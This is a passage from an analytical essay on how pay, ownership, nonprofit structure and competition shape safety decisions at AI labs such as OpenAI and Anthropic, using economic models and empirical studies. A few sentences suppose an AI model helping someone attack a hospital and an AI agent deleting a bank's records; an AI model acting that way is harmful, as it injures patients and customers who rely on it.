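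The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is another response to the worry about money. A founder with $20 billion in stock would keep $4 billion. If the share price fell by 10%, he would lose $400 million, and the causes he supports would lose $1.6 billion. He may mind the second loss more. The pledge makes greed less likely to affect his decisions, but a founder who wants to pay for malaria vaccines also has a reason to want a high share price.

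The pledge may help more when a founder has to consider losing nearly everything, because someone who has already decided to give away most of a fortune has had some practice imagining life without it.

### What researchers know about pay and safety

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy at $100, today's price, and is considering a gamble that is equally likely to raise the price to $150 or cut it to $50. Shareholders would gain nothing on average. The chief executive would make $50 a share if the gamble succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, for an average gain of $25.

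Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, tested whether paying chief executives in stock options makes products less safe. They studied 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, all at public companies whose products, such as food, medicines and medical devices, are regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. They measured how much of each executive's pay came from options over two years and compared it with product recalls in the following year. Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, notes that the researchers counted recalls of products that could cause death or serious harm, as well as recalls of products that could cause temporary or reversible harm.

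This was a correlation. A board that wants rapid growth may both grant generous options and rush product launches, in which case the options would not have caused the recalls.

*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of pay. It examined 1,916 US companies between 2000 and 2018 and measured how much each chief executive's wealth would rise if the share price became more volatile. When that measure was one standard deviation higher, companies had 6.7% more violations of workplace rules, including safety rules, and 5.5% higher penalties. An accounting change in 2005 made options less attractive to companies for reasons unrelated to safety, and violations fell afterwards.

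The effect is real but small. The average company had about 0.4 violations a year, so an increase of 6.7% means roughly one more violation every 37 years. Chircop and colleagues traced the increase to cuts in safety-related spending and heavier workloads. They also found a weaker effect where directors were less busy, which fits the combined view that a board can change how much an incentive matters. This is also a reason to worry about AI company directors who have demanding jobs elsewhere, such as running a bank.

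Options for ordinary employees seem to have the opposite effect. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) found that these options reduced workplace injuries, apparently because staff stayed longer and cooperated more. The benefit was larger where workers could easily change jobs, as AI engineers can. But those workers were protecting themselves and their colleagues. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients suffer most, and the engineers' shares give them a financial reason to care only if the attack also hurts the company.

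Wealth that an executive has already gained can encourage caution. Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes a study in which an increase in prospective option wealth from $18 million to $46 million was associated with 33% more strategic risk-taking. An increase in existing option gains from $13.5 million to $42.5 million was associated with 18% less risk-taking. Early employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have very large gains to protect, so they may be less willing to take risks than recent recruits, though they would be protecting the share price, which is different from protecting the public.

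We can learn little from this research about Altman or Dario Amodei. Wowak and colleagues found that options had little or no effect on chief executives who had founded their companies. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Gilroy (2015) quotes Adam Wowak suggesting that founders care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. The findings are more relevant to the professional managers who may eventually succeed Altman and Amodei.

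Companies can choose less lopsided forms of pay. Executives paid in shares that they must keep for several years lose money when a risky decision fails. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter also considers paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and avoids accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted might score the company generously, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Such shares typically pay out after about three years, but some dangers may take much longer to appear, and few recruits would wait a decade for their pay.

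Bonuses for avoiding accidents could also discourage people from reporting problems. If an engineer recorded a hidden flaw she had found, everyone on her team might lose some of their shares. A company would do better to reward staff for finding flaws before launch and reduce their shares only for harm they had failed to report.

### Preparing for the stock market

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. It had not decided when to list, and said that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now plans to list in 2027.

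The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic would stop a hostile bidder, but public investors can still influence either company by selling its stock. A lower share price reduces what employees earn and forces the company to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises.

OpenAI's managers began adapting before the company had any public shareholders. On December 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to prepare for greater scrutiny, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. "Time-discounted revenue", which values a dollar earned soon more than one earned later, would replace the number of weekly users as the most important business measure. NTV reports that Brockman wanted most projects to show results within about six months.

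Brockman also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" and promised to build safety into everything the company did. He had a defensible reason for the change, since revenue pays for research and cheaper access to AI. But the new measure makes caution look expensive. If a team delays a launch by two months to fix a flaw, its discounted revenue falls immediately, but the accounts can't show the attack that the fix prevented.

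This is more worrying because of the timing. On the day of Brockman's memo, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, some 20% below its internal target. Shares of chipmakers and cloud companies fell sharply the next day. So the share prices of some of OpenAI's suppliers depend on its growth, which gives their executives a reason to want its next model to arrive on time.

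Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look as normal as possible. A prospectus is a poor guide to what managers will do, because lawyers write much of it to prevent lawsuits. But investors who bought shares expecting a normal company may be less patient with an expensive delay.

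Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in December that the company would hold back a model too capable to release safely, and that it had to be able to promise this to customers, regulators and governments in person. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September gives the promise some credibility, but its revenue had grown by about half that quarter. Shelving the next flagship model will be harder if sales are still flat and the listing is a few months away.

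## Limiting the profit that owners can take

If shares give investors and staff a reason to want more risk, a company can limit how much those shares will ever pay, or issue none, as nonprofits do. A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it can't pay that surplus to the people who control it.

The ban on paying a nonprofit's profits to the people who control it is a formal rule, but it works only by changing what those people gain from a decision. If nonprofits were more careful than other companies, the evidence could support both the governance view and the incentive view, but it would fit the combined view best. Economists have predicted which temptation the ban should weaken and by how much.

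### Why buyers might prefer a nonprofit

The law scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Suppose you pay an organization to deliver food to a village on another continent, and you can't check how much arrives. The owners of a for-profit company could send half the food and keep the rest of your money. A nonprofit's managers could not legally keep the difference, so they have less reason to cheat you. Hansmann called this problem contract failure, because a contract does little to protect buyers who can't tell whether the seller has kept it.

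In a 1981 reply to a critic, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker where customers pay for a service, as in nursing homes and summer camps, than where donors pay for it. Most of an AI lab's customers can judge whether its model writes good code, but they can't see how thoroughly the lab checked that the model won't help someone attack a hospital. The patients harmed by such an attack may not be customers of the lab.

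### A founder's choice

Hansmann's argument explains why buyers might like nonprofits, but not why a selfish founder would start one. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explains this with a short model. In the model, a founder picks a legal form, sells a product at a price paid in advance, and then decides how good to make it. Courts can't verify the quality, but buyers correctly predict it from the founder's incentives.

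Suppose the product is an AI model and the hidden quality is weeks of safety testing:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Weeks of testing the founder actually does | The founder chooses |
| q* | Full testing | 10 weeks |
| c(q) | Cost of the testing, which rises faster with each week | q²/2, in millions of dollars |
| b | What each missing week costs the founder in conscience or reputation | $4 million |
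| d | What a dollar of surplus is worth to a founder who can't take it as cash | 80 cents |
| z | What buyers would pay for a fully tested model | $100 million |
| m | How much less they pay for each week they expect to be missing | $10 million |

The price P is therefore z − m(q* − q), where q is the amount of testing buyers expect. A nonprofit's founder has to spend the surplus on perquisites, such as pleasant offices and long holidays. These are worth less to the founder than cash, so d is below 1.

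The buyers have already paid when the founder chooses q, so P is fixed. A for-profit founder wants to maximize P − c(q) − b(q* − q), and therefore tests until the marginal cost of testing, c′(q), rises to b, the guilt avoided by each extra week of testing. In the example, c′(q) = q and b = 4, so the founder stops after 4 weeks.

A nonprofit founder maximizes d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q). A dollar saved by skipping a test is worth only d to this founder, who therefore keeps testing until d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. With b = 4 and d = 0.8, that gives 5 weeks. Because d is below 1 and each additional week of testing is more expensive than the last, the nonprofit founder always tests more than a for-profit founder.

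| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Price | $40 million | $50 million |
| Cost of testing | $8 million | $12.5 million |
| Surplus | $32 million | $37.5 million |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | $32 million | $30 million |
| Cost to conscience and reputation | $24 million | $20 million |
| Founder's net gain | $8 million | $10 million |

So even a selfish founder does better with a nonprofit, because buyers pay $10 million more for a promise they can believe. Buyers would pay another $10 million for a sixth week, which would cost only $5.5 million, but they know the founder would skip it even with a nonprofit.

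The result depends on how much buyers care about testing and how profitable the business is. The founder would choose the for-profit form if buyers took less than $9 million off the price for each missing week of testing, or if they would pay more than $110 million for a fully tested model. In the second case, the surplus is larger, so the founder would lose more by giving up a fifth of it under the nonprofit form. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

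### Whether the model fits an AI lab

The founder in the model has no investors and pays for everything out of sales. OpenAI's nonprofit reported expenses of $51 million in 2018, its last full year without a for-profit subsidiary, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI is on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, nearly 900 times that amount, and a nonprofit can't raise money by offering investors a share of its profits.

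Glaeser and Shleifer allow for donors. A gift to a nonprofit can improve quality, whereas a gift to a for-profit company only makes its owner richer. Once a nonprofit has enough perquisites, such as pleasant offices, another dollar of them is worth very little, so d falls and the temptation to cut corners weakens. They also predict that donations will dry up as a nonprofit finds other income. OpenAI's nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

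An AI lab's leaders may not tire of perquisites so quickly. They can spend almost any surplus on computing power, and someone who wants to build the world's most capable model may value a bigger data center as much as cash. In that case, d is close to 1, and the nonprofit does little more testing than the for-profit would.

Safety also differs from quality in the model, because much of the danger falls on people who aren't buyers. Buyers won't pay much to protect them, so m is small and a selfish founder has no commercial reason to choose the nonprofit form. But m doesn't appear in the rule for how much testing the founder does. If donors or regulators impose the nonprofit form, or the founder chooses it on principle, the model still predicts more testing.

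The commitment is worthless if the founder can collect donations and then convert the organization to a for-profit. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI also said it had no plans for commercial products or joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. A lawyer quoted in the article sees nothing improper in a later change of plan, as long as OpenAI reported it. But donors who gave in 2016 because of those statements may have expected a much stronger commitment than they got.

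Some scholars doubt the basic theory. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that a nonprofit's managers also gain from poor quality, because it takes less effort. An engineer who skips a test finishes work earlier, whoever owns the company. This is a good reason not to expect perfection from nonprofits, but the model doesn't predict perfection, since both founders in the example skip at least half the testing. The ban on taking profits removes one motive for skipping tests, but people may still skip them to save effort.

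*Agents Without Principals*, an article in the New York Law School Law Review, adds that managers without shareholders may waste more than the owners of a for-profit would have taken. Companies can also do good without a ban on paying profits to owners. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) gives the examples of Compartamos and BancoSol, two for-profit lenders that expanded access to capital in developing countries.

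### Hospitals and nursing homes

Patients can rarely judge their own medical care, so hospitals should be a good place to look for the effect. P. J. Devereaux and colleagues (2002) combined 15 observational studies covering about 26,000 US hospitals and 38 million patients. The risk of death was about 2% higher in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 1,000 patients died in a nonprofit hospital, about 51 in 1,000 would die in a for-profit one.

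Differences this small could easily come from where hospitals are or whom they treat. Edward Norton and Douglas Staiger (1994) found that for-profit and nonprofit hospitals in the same area treated similar numbers of uninsured patients. Nonprofits appeared to provide more of this care overall because for-profits had chosen areas where more people had insurance.

Mark Duggan (2000) studied how Californian hospitals responded when the state began paying them more for treating the poor. Private nonprofit hospitals pursued the money as eagerly as for-profit ones did, and largely saved it instead of spending it on better care. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, since nonprofit managers could not keep the gain for themselves.

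Glaeser and Shleifer reply that if courts can't verify the kind of quality that nonprofits provide, researchers probably can't measure it either. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because any study that finds no difference might have measured the wrong thing.

The evidence from nursing homes is stronger. Vikram Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes. Every statistically significant difference favored the nonprofits in 40 of the studies and the for-profits in only three. The other studies had mixed or inconclusive results. Glaeser and Shleifer cite an earlier finding that for-profit homes gave residents more sedatives, which are a cheap way to keep people quiet. But families who choose a nonprofit home may also visit more often and complain sooner, which could explain some of the difference.

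Private equity firms, which typically buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, give managers an unusually strong reason to cut costs. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit US nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. It measures deaths among 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

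After private equity firms bought homes, deaths there rose by only about 2% relative to homes that were not sold. But the purchased homes had also begun admitting healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared patients by how far they lived from a private equity home. People tend to pick a nearby home, so distance affects where they go, but it should have little to do with how sick they are. On this comparison, going to a private equity home raised deaths by 11%. If 15 in 100 patients would otherwise have died, that is between one and two more deaths.

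The researchers also found a likely cause. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a purchase. Interest payments more than tripled. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, put the death toll at 20,150 over twelve years.

Using distance accounts for how patients were matched to homes, but not for how private equity firms chose which homes to buy. The firms preferred larger, urban homes with better-paying patients, and the same owners might have had a different effect elsewhere. Evidence of harm from other studies is mixed. Robert Tyler Braun and colleagues found worse care and higher Medicare spending for long-stay residents, according to Medical Xpress' *Private equity ownership of nursing homes linked to lower quality of care* (2021), while a study of five chains in Ohio found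 little evidence of decline.

All the homes in Gupta and colleagues' study were for-profit, so the study can't show what a ban on profits would achieve. But it is good evidence that stronger profit incentives can kill people who can't judge the care they are getting, even in a heavily inspected industry.

### Companies owned by foundations

OpenAI is now a for-profit company that a charity controls, so it is no longer much like a nonprofit hospital. The best-known companies of this kind are European. The foundation behind the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk holds a little over a quarter of the company's shares but about three-quarters of the votes. Charitable foundations also own or control the brewer Carlsberg and the German engineering company Bosch.

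Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations performed no worse financially than others. Thomsen and several colleagues later found that such companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and were several times as likely to survive for 40 years. They also paid their staff better and kept them longer, which fits Glaeser and Shleifer's prediction that surplus will turn into perquisites.

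Some of this must be a selection effect, because founders usually leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. The studies also measure profits, debt and survival, not harm to the public, and a company that is careful with money can last a century while neglecting other people's safety.

Novo Nordisk also shows that a charitable owner can use its votes to replace a board, and that it may do so for commercial reasons. In October 2025 the company's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after a dispute with the foundation, whose own chairman then took over the board. The foundation wanted the business to sell more, and thought the old board had reacted too slowly as a competitor overtook the company in the American market for obesity drugs.

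### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI tried to raise money from investors while keeping some of a nonprofit's restraint. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would not reach the limit until it had returned $1 billion.

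The cap was meant for a future where OpenAI's AI became almost unimaginably valuable. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that such wealth was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". The cap would also have made some investors more cautious, but only once they had become very rich.

Suppose OpenAI considers a gamble that is equally likely to double the company's value or destroy it. If the stake of the investor who put in $10 million is now worth $100 million, the gamble would leave the investor with either $200 million or nothing. The average is still $100 million, and the cap makes no difference. If the stake is worth $900 million, the investor can gain only $100 million before reaching the cap but could lose everything, and should oppose the gamble.

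In 2019 OpenAI's first investors were far from reaching the cap. If the company was worth $3 billion when they invested, its value had to reach $300 billion before the cap affected them, and more once it had issued new shares. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025 and announced two months later that it would abolish the cap. The cap may therefore have disappeared at about the time it began to affect the earliest investors.

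Later investors negotiated their own limits. OpenAI (2019) expected these to be lower, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Altman put them in "single digits" by 2021. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and be about six times as high after ten.

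Altman defended abolishing the profit cap in a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to serve everyone who wanted its products. According to Fortune (2025), he told reporters that ordinary stock would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies.

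The argument about capital is the better one. An investor choosing between two equally promising labs will prefer the one that doesn't limit the return, and some investors had made their funding conditional on OpenAI adopting a new structure. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the old structure. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that this seems inconsistent with reports that investors had wanted more of OpenAI's October 2024 funding round than was available. Both could be true if the investors who stayed away would have offered better terms.

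The argument about competition is weaker. If many companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to earn enough to reach the caps, so keeping them would have cost investors little. But if OpenAI was likely to reach the caps, the nonprofit was giving up something very valuable.

It received ordinary shares in exchange. Suppose the caps entitled investors and staff to the first $500 billion that OpenAI ever paid out, with the nonprofit getting the rest. Compare that with a 26% stake:

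| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $500 billion figure is hypothetical, and issuing new shares would shrink the nonprofit's 26% stake. But for any similar figure, the exchange makes the nonprofit richer if OpenAI does fairly well and much poorer if it does spectacularly well, which is the case Altman was worried about in 2020.

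### What the Foundation's shares do to its motives

OpenAI's nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, it had been renamed the OpenAI Foundation and held about $140.2 billion of stock in the business and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. By December 2026, it had approved another $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

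None of the Foundation's directors can keep this money, so the ban Hansmann described still applies to them. But they may care a lot about what the money could pay for, as Anthropic's founders may with the shares they have pledged. If a two-month delay lowered OpenAI's share price by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, more than it had pledged to give away in a year.

The risky release described earlier would earn a lab's stockholders $80 million but leave society $100 million worse off. With 26% of the shares, the Foundation would gain about $21 million. A director who believed that every dollar of its grants did $6 of good could conclude that the launch was better for humanity. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions does not clearly exclude this reasoning, because the grants are part of the mission.

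OpenAI presents the link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's growth as an advantage, and in some ways it is. An accident that ruined OpenAI would also ruin the Foundation, so the Foundation's directors have a financial reason to prevent one. But that reason applies only to harm that would lower the share price. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether the product serves humanity is as important as what happens to the money.

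The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more stock later, which pays only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Suppose a careful strategy is certain to make the price rise eightfold, and a reckless one is equally likely to make it rise sixteenfold or fall to zero. The Foundation's ordinary shares are worth the same on average under either strategy, but the warrant pays only if the company chooses the reckless one and the price rises.

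The profit cap had a similar flaw, since the nonprofit received everything above the limits and nearly nothing below them. But that money was distant, and a delay in 2022 would not have visibly reduced what the nonprofit could spend. The Foundation now has an ordinary shareholder's interest in the current share price and a special interest in enormous success.

The OpenAI Foundation could reduce the risk and the temptation by selling some of its ordinary shares and buying other assets, as most charities with a fortune in one company would want to do. Its power over OpenAI's board comes from its Class N stock, so it could probably sell many of its ordinary shares without losing control. A stock market listing would make this easier. But a large sale could push the price down when OpenAI needed to raise money, and most of the Foundation's directors are also responsible for raising that money.

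## Competition, customers and rules that bind every company

Even if the lab with the hidden flaw had no shareholders and its directors cared only about preventing harm, they would still have to consider the rival that is about to launch. If they expected the rival's model to be more dangerous than theirs, they might decide to launch because falling two months behind would leave the world worse off. Directors can reason this way without any conflict of interest, so a better board might make the same choice.

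### A race between two labs

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a short model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's care alone determines the risk of disaster. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ.
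- μ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is the care a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the chance that the team's AI turns out safe if it wins. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

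Suppose two labs have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a care level of *s* = 0.8. Each has a 50% chance of winning, and so a 40% chance of winning safely. If one lab cuts its care to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its chance of winning safely rises to about 42%. The other lab then has a similar reason to cut its own care.

The labs stop cutting care at 0.5, because a lab that went down to 0.4 would lower its chance of a safe success from 25% to 24%. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice. Each lab still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster. If both labs were completely careful, each would have a 50% chance of a safe success.

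The general rule comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by cutting care. Cutting care by a tiny amount ε raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already wins one race in *n*, and those wins become riskier by ε. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team takes complete care.

### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

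Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
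| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility between teams always makes the race more dangerous. Adding more teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

More surprisingly, knowledge can give a team a reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. A leader that knows exactly how far ahead it is can set its level of care no higher than Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, because the runner-up would otherwise find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. A team that doesn't know where it stands has neither reason to gamble, so it chooses a middling level of care.

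The model leaves out a lot, including that real labs release many AI models and can learn from a small accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. A lab that expected to suffer most from its own accident would be more careful.

The model has no directors either, but they are easy to add. One of the two hostile labs that know nothing could have a board that can hold it to complete care. If the rival knows this, its best level of care rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer has to compete with a lab that is cutting corners. The rival wins two races in three, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. Even the restrained lab gains, since its chance of a safe success rises from 25% to 33%.

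One well-governed lab can make a race much safer. But once the rival has relaxed, the restrained lab could raise its own chance to 43% by secretly cutting its care to 0.7. A rival that expects this won't relax, so the board's restraint helps most when outsiders can see that it works.

### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies give much the same reasons for loosening their safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of protection by the time it had a model that needed the third. It released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had by then set rough capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy.

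Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. The old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build.

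A central argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that if one developer paused while its competitors went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

The race model partly supports this argument. Suppose a lab has *e* = 0, so it only wants somebody to succeed safely, and its one rival has a care level of 0.3. The lab's best choice is about 0.63, because a completely careful lab would nearly always lose to the reckless one. However, choosing 0.63 instead of complete care raises the chance of a safe outcome only from 33% to 37%. If the rival's care level is above two-thirds, complete care is best. The argument therefore depends on evidence that competitors are far more reckless, and even then the gain may be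 small.

Other companies have qualified their commitments in similar ways. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

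If every company makes its caution depend on everyone else's, they could all be careful or all be careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows this with a simple game. Two players who always develop safely can each expect 59 points. A player who always develops unsafely against a safe opponent can expect 121.6 unless they lose everything, which happens with probability *p*. Safe play is stable only if (1 − *p*) × 121.6 is at most 59, so *p* must be at least 51.5%. But two unsafe players have no reason to change until *p* passes 92%. Between those figures, both players may keep developing safely or both may keep developing unsafely. In the experiment, falling behind drove players toward unsafe choices.

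*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar middle range in a model of two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. The firms race when the danger is low, and they can't keep racing when it is very high. In between, they might race or slow down together. Patience and faster progress on safety make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

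Changes to Anthropic's 2024 policy required the board's approval, and the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. If Anthropic followed that procedure in February 2026, a board designed to protect the company's safety commitments agreed to weaken one of them. The directors may have found the argument about competitors convincing or deferred to the founders.

The directors and trustees gained some powers over the looser policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both bodies must approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on how little risk Anthropic would add to what competitors already create. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These powers matter because a company can easily abuse the argument that its competitors are just as dangerous.

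A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it becomes hard to keep. If the lab with the hidden flaw dropped its hospital rule a week before launch, few people would call it reliable. Anthropic published its change and its reasons, so outsiders could at least object. But someone who relied on the 2023 policy would have been wrong about what the company would do in 2026.

### Anthropic's six weeks

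On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic loosened its policy, Dario Amodei announced that the company had voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

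Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits, so the company can find better methods and use them in January. Delaying the flagship model could hurt sales but barely change when the most dangerous systems arrive.

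Anthropic also announced, as an experiment, that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, because the wait repeats with every model. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The six-week delay is weak evidence of reliability, because outsiders can't tell how much it cost. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to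 buy the stock that day, so the rise shows little about the delay.

Some of the work also had an ordinary commercial purpose. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its models and intellectual property, which a selfish company would want too. An earlier delay probably did the company more commercial harm. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

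There seems to be no public evidence that the board or the trust demanded the November delay. Amodei announced it and presented it as the company's decision. The directors must at least have had a chance to learn of it by October 26, because American law requires a majority of a company's board to sign a prospectus like Anthropic's. That doesn't show whether they asked for the delay, approved it or merely read about it. The trustees may have heard of it in the regular briefings they are now supposed to receive.

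If Amodei made the decision himself, it is better evidence about his character and incentives than about the trust. A different chief executive could have started training in November without breaking any publicly known rule. A director who wanted to prevent that would have needed three colleagues to agree.

### Who rewards a careful company

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this. The best evidence for a race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months of its first safety policy.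 But companies can copy weaker rules as easily as stronger ones, and all three frameworks now make some protections depend on what competitors do.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that a lab near the front speeds up the race for capabilities while trying to start a race for safety, a tension Amodei acknowledges.

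Customers can also reward safety, at least the kind they notice. Amodei has said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A bank whose AI agent deletes its records will look for another supplier. But the bank may never learn that the model could help someone attack a hospital, and it would lose nothing from such an attack.

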